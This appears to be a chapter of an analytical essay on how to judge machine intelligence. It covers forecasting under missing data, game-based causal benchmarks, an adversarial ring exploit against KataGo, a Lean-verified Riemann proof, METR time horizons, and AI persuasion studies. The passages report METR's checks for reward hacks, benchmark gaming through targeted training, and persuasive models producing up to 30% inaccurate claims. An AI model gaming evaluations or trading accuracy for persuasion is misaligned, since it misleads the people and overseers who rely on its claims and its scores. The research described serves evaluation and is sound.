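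The extension to partly hidden environments holds even for an agent that sees nothing, an odd consequence that Cifuentes acknowledges. The goals refer to the real state of the world, and an agent that wanders at random will eventually pull the lever often enough, so it only has to get the opening bet right. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing how the world works.

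### When part of the evidence is missing

The theorem takes the list of possible states as given. Dominitz and Manski see intelligence mainly as the ability to draw up that list realistically. They say a list that is too short reflects "incredible certitude", or confidence without a credible basis. They use "nihilist" for someone who ignores good information by making the list needlessly long.

One example is an election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported the Republican candidate, Donald Trump. The response rate was below 1.4%. If q is the share of people who respond and s is the support among them, then support in the whole population is s × q if no non-respondent supports the candidate, and s × q + (1 − q) if every non-respondent does. For this poll, possible support ranges from 0.7% to 99.4%. The width of that range is the share of people who did not respond, so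 polling ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow it.

Pollsters report something close to 54.4% because they assume that, within groups of similar people, those who respond hold the same views as those who don't. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Dominitz and Manski consider it far too strong here and recommend weaker assumptions that produce a range. If non-respondents differ from respondents by at most five percentage points in either direction, support lies between 49.5% and 59.3%. Judging whether five points is the right limit requires outside evidence, such as follow-up interviews with non-respondents or comparisons of past polls with election results.

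Predicting the effect of an action involves the same difficulty, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients take a drug and 300 of them recover. If all 1,000 had taken it, between 300 and 800 would have recovered, and the data alone can't narrow that range. If a coin toss decided who got the drug, the two groups should be alike, and 60% is a good estimate of the recovery rate if everyone took it. If the patients chose, the healthier ones may have taken the drug, making 60% too high. Even in a randomised trial, some patients drop out or ignore their assigned treatment, which can bias the estimate.

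Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI will handle such problems better than people. They find that machine learning researchers mostly fill gaps in their data with artificial values, assuming the gaps are random, and they find no published work that gives a range instead. They also reject the common belief that this assumption becomes safe once the data include enough variables. A pollster who knows everyone's age, education and region still doesn't know whether people who answer the phone vote differently from similar people who don't. They don't rule out that a new form of AI could do better.

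Their criticism of these methods is convincing, but it is weaker evidence about what AI systems can do, because they reviewed published techniques for repairing data sets and did not ask a language model to interpret the poll. The calculation above is easy for any current model. The hard part is choosing a credible limit on how much non-respondents differ, and they say human experts disagree about that too.

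### Conditional forecasts are not causal ones

Machines have matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but a question meant to measure the effect of a decision can easily measure something else.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single event. The model's estimate was 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems, and about 8% if it did not. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the pause would make such a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

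The model's explanation shows otherwise. The model gave the pause only a 1.5% chance and reasoned that almost nothing but a severe shock could make a reluctant government adopt one within weeks, so a world with a pause would probably be one where something had already gone badly wrong. This is a sensible way to estimate what to expect on hearing that a pause has passed, but it does not estimate what a pause would cause. Statisticians write the first as P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that X happens, and the second as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen.

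FutureSearch now tells its forecasting system to imagine advising a particular person who is about to make a hard-to-reverse decision, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The company reports that this works for grantmakers. It sells the system, and its evidence is its own reading of the system's reasoning, not scored causal forecasts. The new instructions did not fix the example of the pause.

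Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Astral Codex Ten that a forecaster can instead estimate the outcome for many combinations of circumstances, then compare combinations that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to estimate but easy for a machine. The method works only if it includes the circumstances that matter, so it still depends on the judgement that Dominitz and Manski identify with intelligence.

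About a year before that conversation, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its experts thought machines were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not say whether machines were better or worse than an average smart person.

### Changing one thing in a saved game

Causal forecasts about the real world are hard to score because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. In a computer game, a researcher can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Two studies from 2026 do this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade and fight wars.

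Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, gave language models a written report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. In some runs they also switched a civilisation's government to a republic, or added 500 gold to its treasury, and told the models about the change. Knowing about the change moved the average forecast slightly closer to what then happened for all nine models. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions, 0.165 when the researchers added a meaningless condition, and 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. Because the meaningless condition barely affected its score, the model was clearly reacting to the switch itself and not just to the word "if". Lee and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations, and two kinds of change are too few to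 rank models.

Forecasts in the same game also went wrong in a way that resembles incredible certitude. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) used the game to study forecasts in worlds subject to sudden shocks such as war and conquest. Lee and colleagues reproduce one of its results on the range of values a model gave for a civilisation's future treasury. The true value should fall below the model's 10th percentile about one time in ten, but for the most distant turns it did so about half the time. The model's range of possible futures was too narrow and mostly left out bad outcomes.

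The larger study, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers 475 simulated worlds and 11 language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had to make ordinary forecasts, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive each civilisation was, and predict the effect of edits to the saved game. The researchers replayed each position without an edit, with a real edit, and with a "placebo" edit that should make almost no difference.

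The score for predicted effects is 1 minus the total error divided by the total size of the real effects. If an edit raises a quantity by 10 and the model predicts a rise of 25, the error is 15 and the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that always predicts no change scores 0. With a full view of standard worlds, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, so they would have done better by always predicting no change. Most of them predicted the direction of the effect better than chance but greatly overestimated its size. Their forecasts changed as much after a placebo as after a real edit.

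Chance events in the game explain only part of this. They limit even a forecaster who knows the game's full state and rules to a score of 0.39, but they cannot push a score below zero. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.13 with tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from other worlds. This suggests that the models lacked knowledge of how the game works more than the ability to use it. The result supports Dominitz and Manski's view that data alone cannot settle what an action would do, and counts against any suggestion that a machine cannot use sound assumptions once it has them.

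The models that made the best ordinary forecasts were not consistently best at the benchmark's other tasks, inferring hidden facts and predicting the effects of edits. The benchmark's overall score correlates with real-world forecasting leaderboards, and more closely than with a general index of AI ability, so it seems to measure something relevant outside the game. However, Freeciv's computer-controlled civilisations are far simpler than real governments.

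These tests still lack a good comparison with people. The "expert" in CivWorldBench is a language model with a manual, and the only human forecasters in ForecastBench-Sim were ten members of the general public who answered 24 ordinary questions. Even when averaged, their forecasts scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by giving every possible answer equal probability (lower is better).

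## What does winning at a task show?

Tests of world models try to find out what a system has understood. Many people would skip that question and look at task performance, meaning what the system gets done. Most benchmarks and nearly all employers judge systems this way.

People can judge a system by its results without agreeing on what kind of mind it has. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, and would still do so if researchers found that it had no world model, or a very odd one. Anyone can rerun the match without trusting the developer's account of how the program works. But a win is evidence about the conditions in which it happened, and people routinely generalize from it to opponents the system has not met, problems whose answers nobody can check, and jobs far longer than the test.

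### Instrumental efficiency

The strictest standard for winning is instrumental efficiency, the part of efficiency that concerns strategies rather than estimates. Arbital counts an agent as instrumentally efficient in a domain, relative to a group of people, if its strategy always serves the agent's own goal at least as well as the best strategy those people can think of. A Go program whose only goal is to win makes no mistake when it gives up ten points to make a half-point victory safer, even if spectators would have preferred a larger win.

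A modern chess program meets the standard for an ordinary player. If it makes a move the player didn't expect, the player should conclude that the move is good or that the expected one had a flaw. A grandmaster with hours to think can't always conclude this, because programs far stronger than any human still play moves that look like mistakes, and some of them may be mistakes. A system can therefore beat everyone on average even if a person could improve on a particular decision.

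Companies show the same gap on a larger scale. A company's share price commonly rises just after it dismisses its chief executive, because many investors had seen for years that keeping the executive was a mistake. They had no way to profit by correcting it, so it persisted. Such a company may be the most profitable in its industry even though outsiders can name a better strategy for it. Arbital uses this example to argue that corporations are not already superintelligences. It also held that nobody had yet seen an agent that was efficient relative to all of humanity outside very limited domains, such as tic-tac-toe.

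### Average opponents and worst-case opponents

Go looked like a good candidate for a larger domain, because programs had beaten the best professionals since 2016 and KataGo, which anyone can download, had become much stronger than those professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs beat the second program easily.

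In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker built a small secure group, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Letting KataGo search far longer before each move did not fix the problem.

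KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and such rings presumably came up too rarely in those games to teach it anything. A playing strength rating has the same limitation, since it averages over the opponents a program happens to meet. If a program misjudges one position in a million, opponents will almost never reach that position by accident, but an opponent who knows how to reach it can win every game.

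KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds in which an attacker found weaknesses and the program trained against them, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

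The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to KataGo, because nobody can freeze a human champion and play millions of training games against the copy. We do not know what weaknesses such a search would find. But a human champion who lost to the ring once would not lose to it a hundred times in a row, as the frozen program did. Although KataGo's rating is superhuman, it was not efficient relative to an amateur who had learned one trick.

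### A proof that computers could check

The Riemann hypothesis states that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of one half. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million. Checking individual zeros can never prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many of them.

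Levent Alpöge chose the approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous claim in an easier setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof needs a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a long chain of transformations. HeadTopics' Japanese article *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of serious work to 6 October 2026 and the breakthrough to 15 November. The generalised version of the hypothesis followed a day later.

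Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of a quantity X in the argument. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end. He admits that he is not yet expert in those parts and wrote that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Commentators still dispute how much credit Claude deserves.

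The machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. A conventional write-up would have been useless to reviewers, so Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, across 175,187 files.

Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the statement at the top of a file, but reviewers still have to check that this statement is the famous problem and that no file assumes what it should prove. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compared the five published theorems with the standard hypotheses, searched the files for hidden assumptions, and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three usual axioms. Lean's core program then rechecked every file, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729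 declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems) on which the result rests. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran further checkers, one of which took about three minutes.

The day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of the checkers they used have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. On 25 November a team at Anthropic and Claude posted a 76,000-line version, about 230 times shorter, which passed six checkers.

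People could believe a proof this long because software could check it quickly and with certainty. Suppose each of the 1,484,729 declarations independently had a one-in-a-million chance of hiding an error. The chance that all of them were sound would be only about 23%, and if the chance of an error were one in 10,000, it would be practically zero. When software catches each error, the author can fix it and continue, so a system that often makes mistakes can still produce a flawless argument. The checks also meant that nobody had to trust Anthropic, which had recently sold shares to the public for the first time.

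Checking did not explain why the hypothesis is true, so for now mathematicians can be surer that it is true than of the reason. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in ordinary mathematical language, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

### Work without an answer key

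Automatic checking also helps developers train models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

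According to Business Today, Alexandr Wang infers that models can automate AI research because it takes less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis. He compares the problems by intellectual difficulty but leaves out whether anyone can tell a good answer from a bad one.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this kind of work in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The researchers asked models to design AI evaluations that METR could use. METR's staff scored the designs and found none good enough to use, although designing an evaluation is no harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

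Wang could reply that the models lacked only know-how, since METR's staff know what METR needs and a newcomer does not. That may be part of the explanation, but the work was still unusable. The models are also improving. METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below. There are few judgement tasks, so it is hard to estimate how fast the models are improving at them.

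### Tasks measured in human hours

METR is better known for its time horizons, which express how hard a task a system can do as the time a person would need for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
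2. The AI system attempts each task six times. METR looks for "reward hacks", runs in which the system earned the score without doing the task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

If t is the human time and h the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

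where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success halve each time the length doubles. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours in METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only with that last group.

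Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One, described in Understanding AI, is to write custom graphics-chip code for a trade execution program while preserving all the program's functions, which takes human programmers about eight hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
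|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

Faisal reports that by November 2026 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

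The growth is real, but hours are a less reliable unit than they seem. By May 2026 METR was warning that its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. It had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and the new set also relies mostly on estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relation between human time and difficulty for machines take any smooth shape, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Understanding AI had divided three hours by two seconds to conclude that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could. On Fithian's account, that number compares human times and is a poor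 measure of how much harder the tasks are for a machine.

METR also times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need far less time.

### Work inside companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, unaided, the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that part of the rise could come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

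The averages combine very different success rates. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them, and 25% of those to write code that serves models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Monitoring a training run mostly means noticing when something has gone wrong, while code that serves models has to fit a large existing system and keep working.

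We can roughly compare the two October averages with METR's curve. If we place the two groups of tasks at the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve of METR's form through 46% and 35% gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes. The 50% horizon on METR's tasks was a working week, about 18 times longer.

The investor and author Ramez Naam arrived at a similar figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher. Part of that gap arises because METR times newcomers, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four.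 Messier work probably accounts for much of the rest, as METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

Users value these agents, even though the sixteen-minute figure makes them sound nearly useless. Infobae reports that in a survey at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. A researcher who can run several agents at once and keep only the successful results gains a great deal from a system that fails half the time.

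Agents are much less likely to complete long projects without that supervision. Suppose a week of work consists of ten half-day tasks, each building on the last, and an agent has a 46% chance of succeeding at each. It would finish the whole project about once in 2,400 attempts. Success becomes much more likely if a person catches each failure and has the agent try again, which may be why OpenAI's researchers still check the agents' finished work closely.

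OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra attributed all the model's central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of those researchers credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with key insights that came up in conversation. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

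*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a clearer result from another employer, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave six models tasks from its staff's real work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability. Epoch is one small employer with its own standards, but few benchmarks come closer to the decision a manager makes when hiring.

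### Do the other measures matter only through results?

The strongest argument for judging smartness by task performance is that every other kind of smartness matters because it helps with tasks. An accurate forecast matters because someone will act on it, and computation, knowledge and a good model of the world are also means to getting things done. If two systems did equally well at every task under every condition, it is hard to see what anyone could mean by calling one of them smarter. By a theorem of Richens and colleagues, any system that is competent at long enough goals must also have a world model, so a tester who had established that competence would not need to look for the model separately.

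This argument about what "smarter" should mean is convincing, but it is less help in deciding whether a particular system qualifies, because nobody can observe performance at every task under every condition. A Go program with the blind spot and one without it could have had the same rating for years. Researchers found the flaw in the neural network that predicted orbits almost perfectly only when they tested it on forces. Measures of knowledge, calibration and world models are useful as evidence about tasks that nobody has tried yet. A defender of task performance can accept this, because the measures then matter for what they indicate about results.

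### Preparing for the test

A high score may also reflect preparation for the test. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from late 2025, argues that developers concentrate their training on machine learning and cybersecurity, the areas METR measures, so METR's results are unlikely to carry over to other work. At the time, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. Solving one or two more of them, by luck or by training on similar problems, would have raised a model's time horizon considerably.

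METR's estimates of models' time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because the tasks had changed.

According to Faisal, OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original, easily checked ones. The objection would explain this gap, but so would the newcomers' times and the messiness of real work.

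Practice makes surgeons skilled, and training can make an AI system skilled in the same sense. The objection that the system practised applies only when someone takes its score as evidence of how well it would do on tasks it hasn't practised, such as learning the rules of an unfamiliar game.

The objection that a model may have memorised the answer is weakest against the Riemann proof, because there was no existing answer to memorise. Practice on checkable problems took Claude well beyond its training data, at least with Alpöge choosing the direction. Developers cannot yet offer the same practice in designing evaluations, where a person has to read every attempt and judge its quality.

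## Can a machine be socially more capable than people?

Social competence is harder to measure than mathematical skill because people respond differently to the same words depending on who they think wrote them, while a proof is valid whoever wrote it. The term also covers at least four abilities: reading other people's states of mind, responding in ways they value, changing their beliefs, and cooperating or bargaining with them over time.

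A person or an AI model can be good at one social skill and poor at another. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), which draws on 16,975 messages written by people, found no relation between how much empathy people have and how well they express it. Of the nine AI models compared in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), those best at recognising emotions often failed to stay empathetic through a conversation.

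### Reading other people

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to pick what Alfonso most likely feels (relief). The models averaged 81%, against 56% for people.

The human figure comes from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly on students and paid online workers, so it doesn't measure how well unusually perceptive people do. The questions for three of the tests are online, so the models may have been trained on them. But memorization can't fully explain the results, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, with answers, and the 467 people in the follow-up studies found them about as hard as the originals.

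The answer key is a bigger problem. In another question, a colleague who has just been dismissed starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. You can stay and listen, cancel the meeting, or promise to talk another day. The designers took the correct answer from a theory of conflict management, but a real colleague might prefer to be left alone. A high score shows that a model knows what psychologists recommend for people in general.

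*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) has a better answer key, because the right answer is how Americans on average actually judge everyday behaviour. GPT-4.5's predictions of those judgements had an R² of 0.89 and GPT-5's 0.91, and both models came closer to the consensus than nearly every individual did. On this task, they are superhuman compared with individual people. But a negotiation or a quarrel depends on what one particular person thinks, which may differ from the average.

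Social skill also requires acting on a correct reading of other people. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can predict that its opponent will play rock and still choose scissors, which loses. People seldom do this. The World Cup betting agents that bet against their own reasoning had the same fault.

### Responding in ways people value

Strangers who read replies to someone in distress tend to prefer those written by AI to those written by people. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave three models' answers to 101 Reddit posts average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, while answers by people with a psychology background averaged 3.71. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found the same preference when the human writers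 were trained crisis responders.

However, people are somewhat more likely to choose empathy from a human than from an AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a painful event and then choose between a deck of replies marked "human" and one marked "AI". In the first three of their four experiments, participants chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. They still rated the AI replies higher, by 0.83 points for empathy on a seven-point scale in the second experiment. The gap shrank to 0.18 in the third, where the human replies were a selected set that included some by crisis responders, so most of the AI's lead had come from the ordinary quality of the human replies.

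How close people feel to a conversation partner can depend more on whether it is labelled human or AI than on what it writes. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 German students exchange increasingly personal answers with an unseen partner for 15 minutes. The partner's answers were prepared in advance, some by real students and some by PaLM 2, an old Google model playing invented students. When participants believed they were talking to a person, the deeper questions brought them closer to the AI than to the real students, apparently because the AI revealed more about its made-up life. When they were told the partner was an AI, they wrote shorter answers and felt less close. Not every experiment finds this effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*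 (2026), readers preferred AI relationship advice however it was labelled, but 31% of them failed a check on what they had been told, so many may not have noticed the label.

These are all ratings of a few messages, and a longer experiment came out differently. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting a random fellow student every day, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one-sentence journal entries. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people need to give support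 as well as receive it, and improving the bot's replies would not let them do that.

### Changing people's minds

The strongest evidence that a machine can be socially more capable than people concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments with 18,978 conversations. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, texted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and participants were not told which. The persuasive effect is the shift in their agreement compared with the shift among people who had chatted about something neutral.

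The human side was strong. It included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
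| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from a separate analysis that compares persuaders only within the same experiment. In that analysis, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was not statistically significant. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was demonstrably better than the average AI.

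A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale can change many people's positions. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

### Is it a social skill?

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

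The longer messages contained more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the slowed AI. Across all the groups, human and machine, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive because it can deliver more information.

That may slightly understate the humans' ability. Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or timed them well. When the researchers compared persuaders at equal numbers of claims, including the slowed AI, people were 1.4 points ahead, a difference just short of statistical significance.

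An earlier experiment, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, measured other possible sources of persuasive power. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report these gains:

| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Different later training, same size of model (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
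| Instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person it is talking to | 0.4 |

Tailoring an argument to the listener is the most obviously social skill in the table, and it adds the least. Models told to use moral reframing, or the patient listening that canvassers practise, were less persuasive than models given the plain instruction. Supplying facts and writing hundreds of words in a second depend on knowledge and speed rather than social skill. Training is harder to classify because it could teach a model to understand its audience or just to say more. But the more persuasive version of GPT-4o also made more claims when told to use facts. Patience doesn't explain the AI's lead either, because the slowed AI kept people talking for as many turns as the fast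 one.

The AI's victory is still real, because a campaign that needs votes has no reason to care whether its advocate is perceptive or merely fast. But the reason for the lead affects where it should carry over. Nobody can take in 294 words in a second on the telephone or in a meeting, so a speaking AI would lose much of its advantage in volume. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations between strangers, and they note that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than their debaters.

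### Accuracy, time and action

Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced about 30% inaccurate claims, compared with 16% in the average condition.

False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became no more convincing. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether participants felt lied to (0.05). Some of the AI models in those experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

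The effects fade with time, and one month after the 2025 conversations, 36% to 42% of the shift remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the 2026 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Getting people to act may take different skills from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short chat with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by up to 19.7 percentage points on average across one experiment. But the models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies. The chats mostly got signatures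 from people who already agreed. The study had no human persuaders to compare with the AI.

In a later test, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

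Giving away part of a pound goes only slightly against a person's interests, so the result is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion.

### Partners who remember

The emotional-intelligence test and the persuasion experiments covered only single encounters. In ongoing relationships, people remember how someone treated them, and they can retaliate or warn others. A response that earns full marks once may be a poor one if the other person sees it as a trick or gets it word for word every week.

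Debt collection has most of these features and real money at stake. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers. The lender left nearly all overdue debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI permanently and passed larger ones to people by the sixth day. Among debts just above and just below that limit, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount a month after the due date. After a year the gap was still about 5 points.

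The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. AI callers handled half of them for the first five days before people took over on the sixth, while people handled the other half throughout. The AI's shortfall was 12 points on day five and 0.8 points on day 30, and it barely shrank over the next 11 months. In each of the following 12 months, borrowers whom the AI had called first were 1 to 2 points more likely to pay late. The effect of a bad first call from an unskilled human caller wore off within days. Fewer borrowers made promises to the AI, and those who did broke them more often.

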